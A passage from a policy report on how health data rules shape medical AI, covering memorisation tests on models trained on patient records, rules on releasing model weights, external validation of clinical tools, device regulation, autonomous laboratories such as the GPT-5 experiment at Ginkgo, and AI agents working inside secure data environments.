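The main model memorised a little about its training patients as a group, but not enough to expose any of them reliably. The test can detect strong memorisation, as the overtrained model shows. The weak result is also reassuring because the main model was large enough for its data to have plenty of room to memorise. It had 49.5 million parameters for 290 million tokens, or about 6 tokens per parameter, while Epic's researchers recommend 75.

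Clinical notes are much riskier. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) further trained an existing language model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals, which they deliberately did not de-identify. The model's first-listed diagnosis was correct 54.8% of the time, up from 48.6% before the training. It also reproduced 3,192 identifying details, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. In a sample of 200 outputs, the team found 98 other sensitive items, such as a history of drug use, that standard de-identification would not have removed.

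Stopping the training early would not have solved the memorisation problem, because in a related model memorisation had already risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while accuracy kept improving until the seventh. When the researchers supplied more of a record, the models repeated more of the rest.

These results suggest that a model trained on coded records is much less likely to expose patients than one trained on notes. But both tests of coded records used data from the same Boston hospital and tried only a few attacks. Researchers chose MIMIC-IV because they could download it and so knew exactly who was in the training data. The rules that protect the records used to train Epic's Curiosity models and Foresight prevent outsiders from testing this way whether those models leak patient data.

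### May the weights leave?

American, European and British bodies have responded to this risk differently, and NIH has been the strictest. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies the weights of a generative model trained on its controlled genomic data as a derivative of the data. Researchers may share the model only with collaborators NIH has also approved, and must delete it when the project ends, though they can apply to renew the project. The rule applies until NIH issues fuller guidance, and it makes no exception for a model that passes a privacy test.

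Two months later, NIH asked for better approaches in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). In December 2025, NIH proposed putting more health and imaging data under controlled access, but the proposal has no rule for sharing models trained on those data. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) responded by asking NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments.

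The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, prefers to judge each model separately. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting anyone's personal data from it, directly or through queries, is "insignificant". The opinion doesn't settle the matter for hospitals because it excludes special-category data, which include health data, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

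The board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) add that the same data can be anonymous for one recipient and personal for another. Consultation on the draft closed on 30 October, Inside Privacy (2026) reports. The principle could help medical AI, because a team might be able to send model weights to a hospital that tightly controls access to them, even if the team could not post them online.

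*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) points out that the draft guidelines call for testing without explaining what makes a test good enough. The risk must be insignificant for every individual, but most tests report an average. Suppose a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand. A check of 1,000 patients would produce about one false flag by chance, so a few more flags would not stand out. If three patients in every thousand were exposed, the test could easily miss them. At that rate, 3,000 people would be exposed in the test project's million records.

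UK Biobank's Oversight Committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a trained model to reproduce participants' data. It raised this for urgent review but did not report testing it. The results for coded records suggest the warning is too strong for a model like Delphi-2M, though the risk might be different for genomes and scans.

In the meantime, officials who run secure environments have to decide whether models trained there can be released. According to Brännvall and colleagues, before a model leaves a Finnish environment, Findata asks how the applicant built it and plans to use it, and attack tests are one of many things it considers. British researchers have developed software, described in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, that checks a model's type and settings before training and runs attacks on the finished model. The early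 check can save a team from spending weeks on a model that could never be released.

### What it costs to keep a model inside

Nobody can withdraw published weights if a better attack appears. Brännvall and colleagues compare publishing weights with running a query service, in which the developer keeps the model and returns only its answers. The developer can limit the number of questions or shut the service down, but users keep the answers they already have. A service also makes outside researchers depend on the developer, who can change the model between two tests or refuse access to critics.

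Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much a model can leak about any one patient. The developer adds random noise during training so that the finished model is nearly the same with or without that patient's record. The limit holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which matters because model weights can't be recalled once they are released. But the noise makes the model less accurate, and Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed in 2019 that the loss is largest for groups with little training data. A model that protects the privacy of patients with rare diseases could therefore make its worst predictions for them.

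Once a secure environment deletes the training records, nobody can repeat the comparison between patients who were in the data and patients who were not, so the best time to test a model is before it leaves the environment. NIH's rule also requires deleting the model, so nobody can later check a published claim about its accuracy.

The evidence so far doesn't justify banning the export of every medical model, although such a ban is easy to enforce. Models trained on free text need the strictest control. A team could reasonably release the weights of a model trained on coded records after independent attack tests that focus on the most exposed patients.

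### Does the model work for other patients?

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies that tested finished models on patients from a different place or population, a step called external validation. Performance was lower outside the original setting in all six. The largest drop was in an image-reading model tested on older trauma patients. It still caught about 86% of cases, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, which would raise false alarms from 60 to 300 per 1,000 patients without the condition. The accuracy of a model trained on scans from several hospitals fell only from 92.3% to 91.1% at other hospitals.

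Medical AI can work less well for groups missing from its training data. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports that software for outlining skin lesions scored 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The correct dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, varies as much as threefold between ethnic groups, but *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* found no recent dosing studies from Africa or South America. Seven studies claimed external validation, but none tested the model on a different ethnic group, and most used later patients from the same institution.

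The best-known failure involved Epic's sepsis warning tool, which Wong and colleagues tested in 2021 on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the team measured 0.63. The tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic objected that hospitals are meant to tune the tool before using it. But hundreds of hospitals had the tool before an outside team published a test on this scale.

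Independent tests of medical AI are rare. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* found external or multicentre validation in only 5.5% of the records it examined. Of 169 studies of AI for kidney disease, 136 had no clear independent test of any kind, according to *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*. *From bedside to bench* adds that hospitals have to repeat tests even after a good result elsewhere, because patients and treatments change.

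### Which regimes make testing easier?

Data rules need not prevent external validation, because developers can send the model to the site that holds the records and have it tested there. Only a table of accuracy figures has to leave the site.

In the United States, this is easy for a hospital that has both the records and a licence for the software, as the sepsis study shows. It is harder for independent researchers who have neither, as with the Curiosity models.

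England could test a model on data from nearly its whole population and compare results by region or ethnic group, but the developer would have to get the model into an NHS environment and find enough computing power there. UK Biobank's committee also wants its future airlock to control what researchers bring in. This precaution is sensible but could slow outside tests.

The European Health Data Space could help more with testing than with training. Its permitted uses include testing algorithms, so from 2029 a developer could apply to test one model on patient data from several countries. Only non-personal data may leave the secure environment, but this would matter little because accuracy figures for large groups are not personal data. In China, a developer usually needs an agreement with each hospital. PANDA's team reached agreements with nine hospitals outside its own institute, but no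 public body gives critics of the model the same access to data.

Privacy rules can also hide poor performance in small groups. The patients who are easiest to identify are often the ones on whom a tool most needs testing. Statistics Denmark releases only table cells with at least three people, which could block results for a rare disease in one immigrant community. HIPAA's safe harbor method puts everyone aged 90 or over in one group, so a tester can't see whether a tool gets worse between 90 and 100. Volunteer collections also leave gaps, because the sickest patients are less likely to join.

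### What regulators ask for before and after approval

Device regulators can require testing that developers would otherwise skip, and they do so under separate laws from those on data access.

| | Before approval | When the software changes | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually evidence that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale | No new application for changes the FDA approved in advance | Makers report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions |
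| EU | For most AI software, a check by a private certifier, with further AI Act duties to come | A new check for significant changes | Makers must run a monitoring plan |
| UK | A similar check, with earlier supervised use under consideration | Draft guidance due by December 2026 | The regulator is testing ways to monitor devices |
| China | National review for high-risk software | A new review if performance changes significantly | Makers report adverse events |

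The United States has the most developed system for updating medical AI. Under a predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in 2022, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. For example, a company might plan to retrain a tool on images from a new scanner and promise to release the update only if the tool still finds 90% of tumours. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make that change without applying again. This favours companies that can keep getting new data, so a small developer whose licence to use patient records has expired would gain little from it.

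Many medical AI tools never go through FDA review. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports doctors' decisions from the definition of a medical device, and hospitals used Epic's sepsis tool without FDA authorisation. A hospital's own test may be the only independent test of such software.

To get high-risk systems approved under the EU's AI Act, developers will have to show that their training and test data represent the people on whom hospitals will use the system. High-risk systems include most medical AI that a certifier must check. The Act also lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, developers must follow existing device rules, which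 require clinical evidence but are less specific about training data. Even with the delay, many developers will have to show that their data are representative before the European Health Data Space makes broader data available in 2029.

Britain is moving toward continuous monitoring of medical AI. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in health care, according to *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (MHRA, 2026). The commission wanted the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, to rely less on a single assessment before sale. The MHRA is considering letting promising tools into the NHS earlier, under close supervision, while it gathers evidence. It will publish a timetable for the reforms by spring 2027.

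The MHRA also runs a programme called AI Airlock, which lets developers try out regulatory methods on real products with the regulator and NHS partners. It is unrelated to the checks on files that leave a secure environment. The programme's third phase, which opened for applications in October, focuses on monitoring devices after hospitals start using them. The results will feed into MHRA guidance, but they can't yet show whether the approach makes patients safer.

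China's regulator puts AI software that helps doctors make important decisions in its highest risk class. Under its 2022 review guidance, developers have to explain how well their training data cover different hospitals and patients. If a company retrains the software and its performance differs significantly from the registered version, the company must apply for a change to the registration. Because the comparison is with the registered version, a developer can't avoid review by making many small changes.

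Approval of a medical AI tool doesn't give its manufacturer access to data on what happens to patients afterwards. To find the cancers a tool missed, someone has to link its results to diagnoses made months later, perhaps at another hospital. Danish authorities could do this for every patient through the national cancer register. An American hospital may never learn that a patient it cleared had a tumour removed elsewhere.

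## Do health data rules steer where AI runs experiments?

Models such as Delphi-2M and PANDA learn from data on past patient care, whereas autonomous experimentation, in which AI directs laboratory robots, produces new data. The robots mostly handle proteins, cells and chemicals, so rules on patient records affect only part of the work.

### From a question to a first patient

The cholesterol drugs called PCSK9 inhibitors show how human data can start the process. In the 2000s, geneticists found that people born with a faulty copy of the PCSK9 gene had low cholesterol and less heart disease. Drug companies then developed medicines that block the protein the gene makes. A team with an autonomous laboratory could follow a similar path today:

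1. A researcher or an AI agent (a program that plans a task and carries it out with software tools) compares genomes with medical records to find a protein worth blocking.
2. A model proposes a batch of experiments, such as 300 small proteins that might stick to the target.
3. Robots make the proteins and measure how well each one binds.
4. The model studies the results and proposes the next batch. The loop repeats until a candidate is good enough or the money runs out.
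5. After safety tests, often in animals, doctors give the candidate to a small number of people.

Health data rules matter mainly in the first and last steps. Even the first step may not need individual records, because projects such as FinnGen publish summary statistics that anyone can download. OpenAI has released a plugin that connects AI models to more than 50 public databases, including some on human genetics and clinical evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. Rules about people apply to the laboratory steps only if the robots work on patient material, such as tumour cells. Donors' consent then matters, as do China's controls on human genetic resources.

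### Cheaper proteins at Ginkgo

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, ran one of the best-documented experimental loops in biology. They worked on cell-free protein synthesis, in which staff break open bacteria and use the contents to make a protein in a tube. The mixture also needs DNA encoding the protein, along with salts, sugars and other chemicals. Changing one ingredient alters the best amount of another, so finding a cheap recipe takes many attempts.

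*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a lab in which OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed experiments and robots ran them. GPT-5 wrote 78 recipes for each plastic plate, and software checked that the robots could carry out the design, for instance that the volumes fitted in the wells. The robots mixed four copies of each recipe, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how much of a green fluorescent protein had formed. GPT-5 then received the yields, wrote notes interpreting the results, and designed the next plates.

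In six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes. The cheapest recipe made protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best recipe in the earlier literature, and yielded 3.04 grams per litre, compared with 2.39.

GPT-5 doesn't deserve all the credit. The new recipe cost about 23% less per litre, but roughly five-sixths of that saving came from using less bacterial extract and DNA, and the team had fixed both amounts for all its standard reactions. Staff also improved the extract and DNA partway through, at about the time they gave GPT-5 internet access and the earlier team's paper. GPT-5's contribution is clearer in the other chemicals, whose cost fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein. Before it saw the paper, GPT-5 had also suggested several of the cheap ingredients that made the earlier recipe work.

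People still prepared and loaded the materials and wrote all the instructions for the robots. Two of the first 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error that left only two sugars in every well. The savings may not carry over to other proteins. When the team tried one of its best recipes on twelve others, only six appeared in amounts visible in a standard test.

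Smith and colleagues used a common gut bacterium and a well-known test protein, so the experiment needed no patient data.

### Proteins from GPT-6

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code (OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*). The protein company Onava worked with OpenAI on the laboratory tests. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) gives the results:

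| What the models designed | Designs tested | Designs that bound their target |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies, a small type of antibody | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| New versions of fragments from five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The first task was the hardest because the other two started from molecules that already bound. The 10.9% result on that task is below the 19% that the developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported for their own targets. GPT-6.2 also used specialised models to supply the amino acid sequences and select which candidates to test. In a computer-based comparison, OpenAI's newest internal model met the design requirements 43.7% of the time, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but nobody has yet confirmed that advantage in a laboratory.

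The models started from the three-dimensional shapes of the target proteins and needed no patient records. The specialised models that GPT-6 competes with don't need them either. Biohub, an American research organisation, trained its protein model on about 2.8 billion sequences from across all forms of life. OpenAI's earlier model for the company Retro Biosciences also learned from protein sequences and information about their evolution and function (OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*).

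### A drug that needed patients at both ends

Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, did depend on human data. Insilico Medicine's software identified the drug's target partly by analysing gene activity in tissue from people with fibrosis. A second program generated candidate molecules, and chemists made fewer than 80 of them. People did most of the laboratory work, so the process wasn't fully autonomous.

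The first volunteers received a tiny dose in Australia in 2021, and larger safety trials followed in New Zealand and China. In 2025, Xu, Ren and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a trial of 71 patients at Chinese hospitals. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fallen by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each group had only about 18 people, so chance could account for much of the difference.

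The tissue data came from research collections that scientists can use from almost anywhere, but the trials had to take place where hospitals had patients and regulators allowed a quick start.

### Where the laboratories are

These examples show the range of places and funders:

| Place | Laboratory | Main work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, US | Ginkgo | Experiments for outside clients | Shareholders and customers |
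| Richland, Washington, US | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Microbes | US government |
| San Francisco Bay Area, US | Anthropic | Drug research | Anthropic |
| Liverpool, UK | Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine | Infections | A $23 million project at a charity that relies on grants |
| Suzhou, China | Insilico Medicine | Drug targets | Private investors |
| Amsterdam, EU | Cradle | Protein design | Venture capital, much of it American |
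| Gothenburg, Sweden | Chalmers University of Technology | Yeast biology | Swedish research foundations |

The Washington state laboratory broke ground on its new facility in October 2026 and will let researchers use the automated equipment for free (Stiffler, 2026, *New facility at Washington national lab will give researchers free access*). Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) links Anthropic's laboratory to its stated interest in treatments for rare diseases. Pharmaceutical Business Review's *LSTM opens $23m robotic AI lab for infection research* covers the Liverpool laboratory.

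Backers of autonomous laboratories mostly talk about national competition and speed. In its press release on the GPT-5 work, Ginkgo Bioworks argued that the United States needs AI and autonomous laboratories to stay competitive in science, and praised the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to bring AI into research. OpenAI argued that much of biology moves only as fast as scientists can repeat experiments (*GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, 2026). Competition explains why a government pays for a laboratory on its own soil, but it does little to explain why a company chooses one country over another. Ginkgo's founders, for example, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and stayed nearby.

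The people who use a laboratory also don't need to be near it. Ginkgo's "cloud laboratory" takes orders over the internet, and OpenAI is based on the other side of the country. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock, on work ranging from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. Smith and colleagues found that materials cost more than staff, so low wages offer little advantage either. A country with good suppliers of chemicals and DNA may therefore attract more of these laboratories than one with cheap technicians or a large biobank.

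### AI agents inside secure environments

AI agents are more likely to run into health data rules in the first step, when they search patients' records for a research question. Few biobanks publish rules for agents, so agents fall under the general terms on logins and data sharing, which assume a human user. The European Health Data Space, for example, gives access only to named people, so an agent would have to work under the login of a researcher who was responsible for what it did.

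If the agent's model runs on the developer's servers, every prompt that contains a patient's record sends that record out of the environment. PhysioNet, the site that distributes MIMIC, therefore tells users not to put its restricted data into ordinary chatbots. It allows some cloud services that neither keep the prompts nor let staff read them. Private suppliers in the United States can negotiate their own terms, as they did when physicians connected Meta's model to a commercial database of medical records.

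If a model runs inside the environment that holds the health records, no record has to leave, but someone must bring in the model's weights and supply the graphics processors. Brännvall and colleagues describe environments where users need permission to import outside data and the operator decides how much computing power they get. The EU's draft guidelines judge anonymity by who has access to the data, so giving access to an AI agent that can try thousands of ways to single someone out could change the assessment, even if the data stay the same.

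*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that an outside AI write the research plan and list the data it needs, and that the data holder's own certified agents test the hypothesis. This resembles OpenSAFELY, where researchers send code to the records. The proposal is based on the claim that American and European law strictly prohibits exposing health records to outside agents, which overstates US law because HIPAA doesn't cover de-identified records. Still, the idea would suit public data holders in Europe if they could afford to certify and run the agents.

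Developers can test AI agents on artificial records before using real ones. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) provides a synthetic biobank with tables of diagnoses, medicines and protein measurements. The agent has to link the tables itself, write programs to analyse them, and run virtual experiments on a limited budget. No patient is at risk, and the system records every analysis, as the operators of a real biobank would also want.

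An airlock built for human researchers will struggle with the number of files AI agents ask to export. UK Biobank thought it would need a large staff just to check what people exported, and an agent could request hundreds of tables in an afternoon. Checking each table separately would also miss some disclosures. Suppose one table shows that 12 of 41 patients at a clinic have HIV, and another, which leaves out the one patient born in 1931, shows 11 of 40. Both would pass a rule against small numbers, but together they reveal that patient's diagnosis. The airlock therefore has to compare each request with everything the project has already exported.

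Agents also write a lot of prose. GPT-5's notes at Ginkgo discussed surprising results in detail, which is useful in work on salt solutions. Similar notes on a surprising patient could amount to a case history, and software designed to check tables would miss them. The automated airlock that UK Biobank plans for 2027 will therefore need to check text as well as numbers to handle agents safely.

### Routes to a first trial

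Before anyone takes an AI-designed drug, the team needs permission for a trial, and the wait depends on the country:

| Route | Who decides | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The FDA can object, and an ethics board must approve | 30 days for the FDA |
| United Kingdom | The MHRA and an ethics committee, in a combined review | 30 days for a first decision |
| EU | National regulators and ethics committees, through one portal | 60 days, or up to 106 if they ask questions |
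| China, drugs | The national drug regulator, plus ethics committees | 60 working days, or 30 for some innovative drugs |
| China, new biomedical technologies | The hospital's own committees, which report to the government afterwards | Depends on the hospital |

The last route comes from the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), often called Order No. 818, which took effect on 1 May 2026. It covers treatments and tests that act on human cells or molecules and that Chinese clinics don't yet use. Only top-grade hospitals may run clinical studies of them, and only with earlier laboratory or animal evidence that the technology is safe and effective. The hospital's academic and ethics committees must both approve the study. The hospital then has five working days to file it with the National Health Commission,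 which can suspend or end the study if it finds serious risks.

Chinese hospital doctors were already running such trials, often of cell therapies. Sami (2026) reports in *China’s new IIT rules expected to wipe out ‘gray market’* that the order tightens supervision but makes the route legitimate. According to BioCentury's *New rules add rigor while fueling China’s gene and cell therapy engine* (2026), it keeps the fast timelines that gave China an advantage. The law firm Han Kun (2025) notes that companies can also start these studies if they have a legal entity in China and work with a qualifying hospital.

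Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *China New Biomedical Technology Regulations (Order No. 818) Enter into Force* that a company that starts quickly this way may not be able to use the data directly when it applies to sell a drug. To turn the technology into routine treatment instead, the company needs the commission's approval and consistent results from several hospitals. The treatment must also be highly personalised or meant for a rare disease, and no drug that works in a similar way can be on sale or in late-stage trials in China. Hospitals can't charge patients during the research but can once the commission approves routine use.

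These conditions limit how much the route helps AI-designed medicine. A cell therapy made for one patient could qualify, but a pill such as rentosertib, or a mass-produced protein designed by GPT-6, would normally go through the drug regulator because a factory can make it in standard form. Hospitals have some freedom because their committees decide whether a study fits the order.

Other countries are also trying to shorten the wait. Britain's combined review became law in April 2026, and the EU's proposed Biotech Act would cut the limit from 106 days to about 75. In November 2025, FDA officials proposed a way to use evidence from only a few people to approve gene therapies made for individual patients.

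Health data rules still apply during a trial, although doctors can ask each participant for consent in person. China's Order No. 818 requires written consent and protection of participants' personal information, and hospitals must keep records for 30 years. Most of this would be familiar to a European or American hospital. Foreign companies face a bigger obstacle, because they need a Chinese partner if the study uses genetic material.

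### Who sets the safety rules in the laboratory

Health data regulators do not regulate what a robot makes from bacteria. In the United States, institutions that receive NIH money must follow the agency's rules on genetically engineered organisms, and local biosafety committees review the work. A privately funded company may fall outside those rules, much as it can fall outside the Common Rule. Britain's Health and Safety Executive inspects laboratories, EU countries enforce common standards on containing dangerous organisms, and China has had a national biosecurity law since 2021.

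None of these systems was designed for experiments chosen by AI. Several companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences and screen their customers, and the Biotech Act would require such checks in the EU. AI developers also set their own limits on the biological help their models give.

At Ginkgo, software checked whether the robots could carry out GPT-5's designs, but not whether the results would be dangerous. The limits on what the model could do were a stronger protection. It could choose only from chemicals that staff had bought, and it couldn't write the robots' instructions. Smith and colleagues chose these limits to keep the model focused on useful experiments, but the limits would also make misuse harder. Developers will be tempted to loosen them as models improve.

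Health data practice offers a model for protecting biological data that could help someone cause harm. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes keeping the most hazardous data in secure environments like those used for patient records, where approved developers could train AI on it without taking copies. Staff would check outgoing files for dangerous biological information as well as personal details. Someone who can spot a table that identifies a patient may not recognise a hazardous sequence, so a health data agency would need additional expertise to do both checks.

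### How much of the location do data rules explain?

Health data rules explain very little about where laboratory robots are. Ginkgo's experiment involved no patients, so no privacy law would have stopped it from running in Copenhagen or Shanghai. The equipment was in Boston, and OpenAI had the money and the model. The GPT-6 designs fit this pattern. But few cases have been published, and companies chose which ones to publicise, so the rules could still affect laboratories that keep their work private.

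Data rules have more influence over who can begin the research than over where the experiments run. A team that needs individual genomes and medical histories may have to work with FinnGen or wait for UK Biobank to reopen, wherever its robots are. Once a drug is ready for human trials, trial law matters more than privacy law. Companies gave the first dose of rentosertib in Australia, where an ethics committee can approve most early trials without a full review by the national regulator.

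This could change if robots began testing drugs on cells from thousands of patients, with each sample linked to the patient's medical history. Suppliers can ship bacteria and chemicals to any laboratory, but they can't supply consenting donors with 40 years of hospital records. A Nordic biobank that can contact its donors again would then have a strong case for hosting the laboratory as well as the data.
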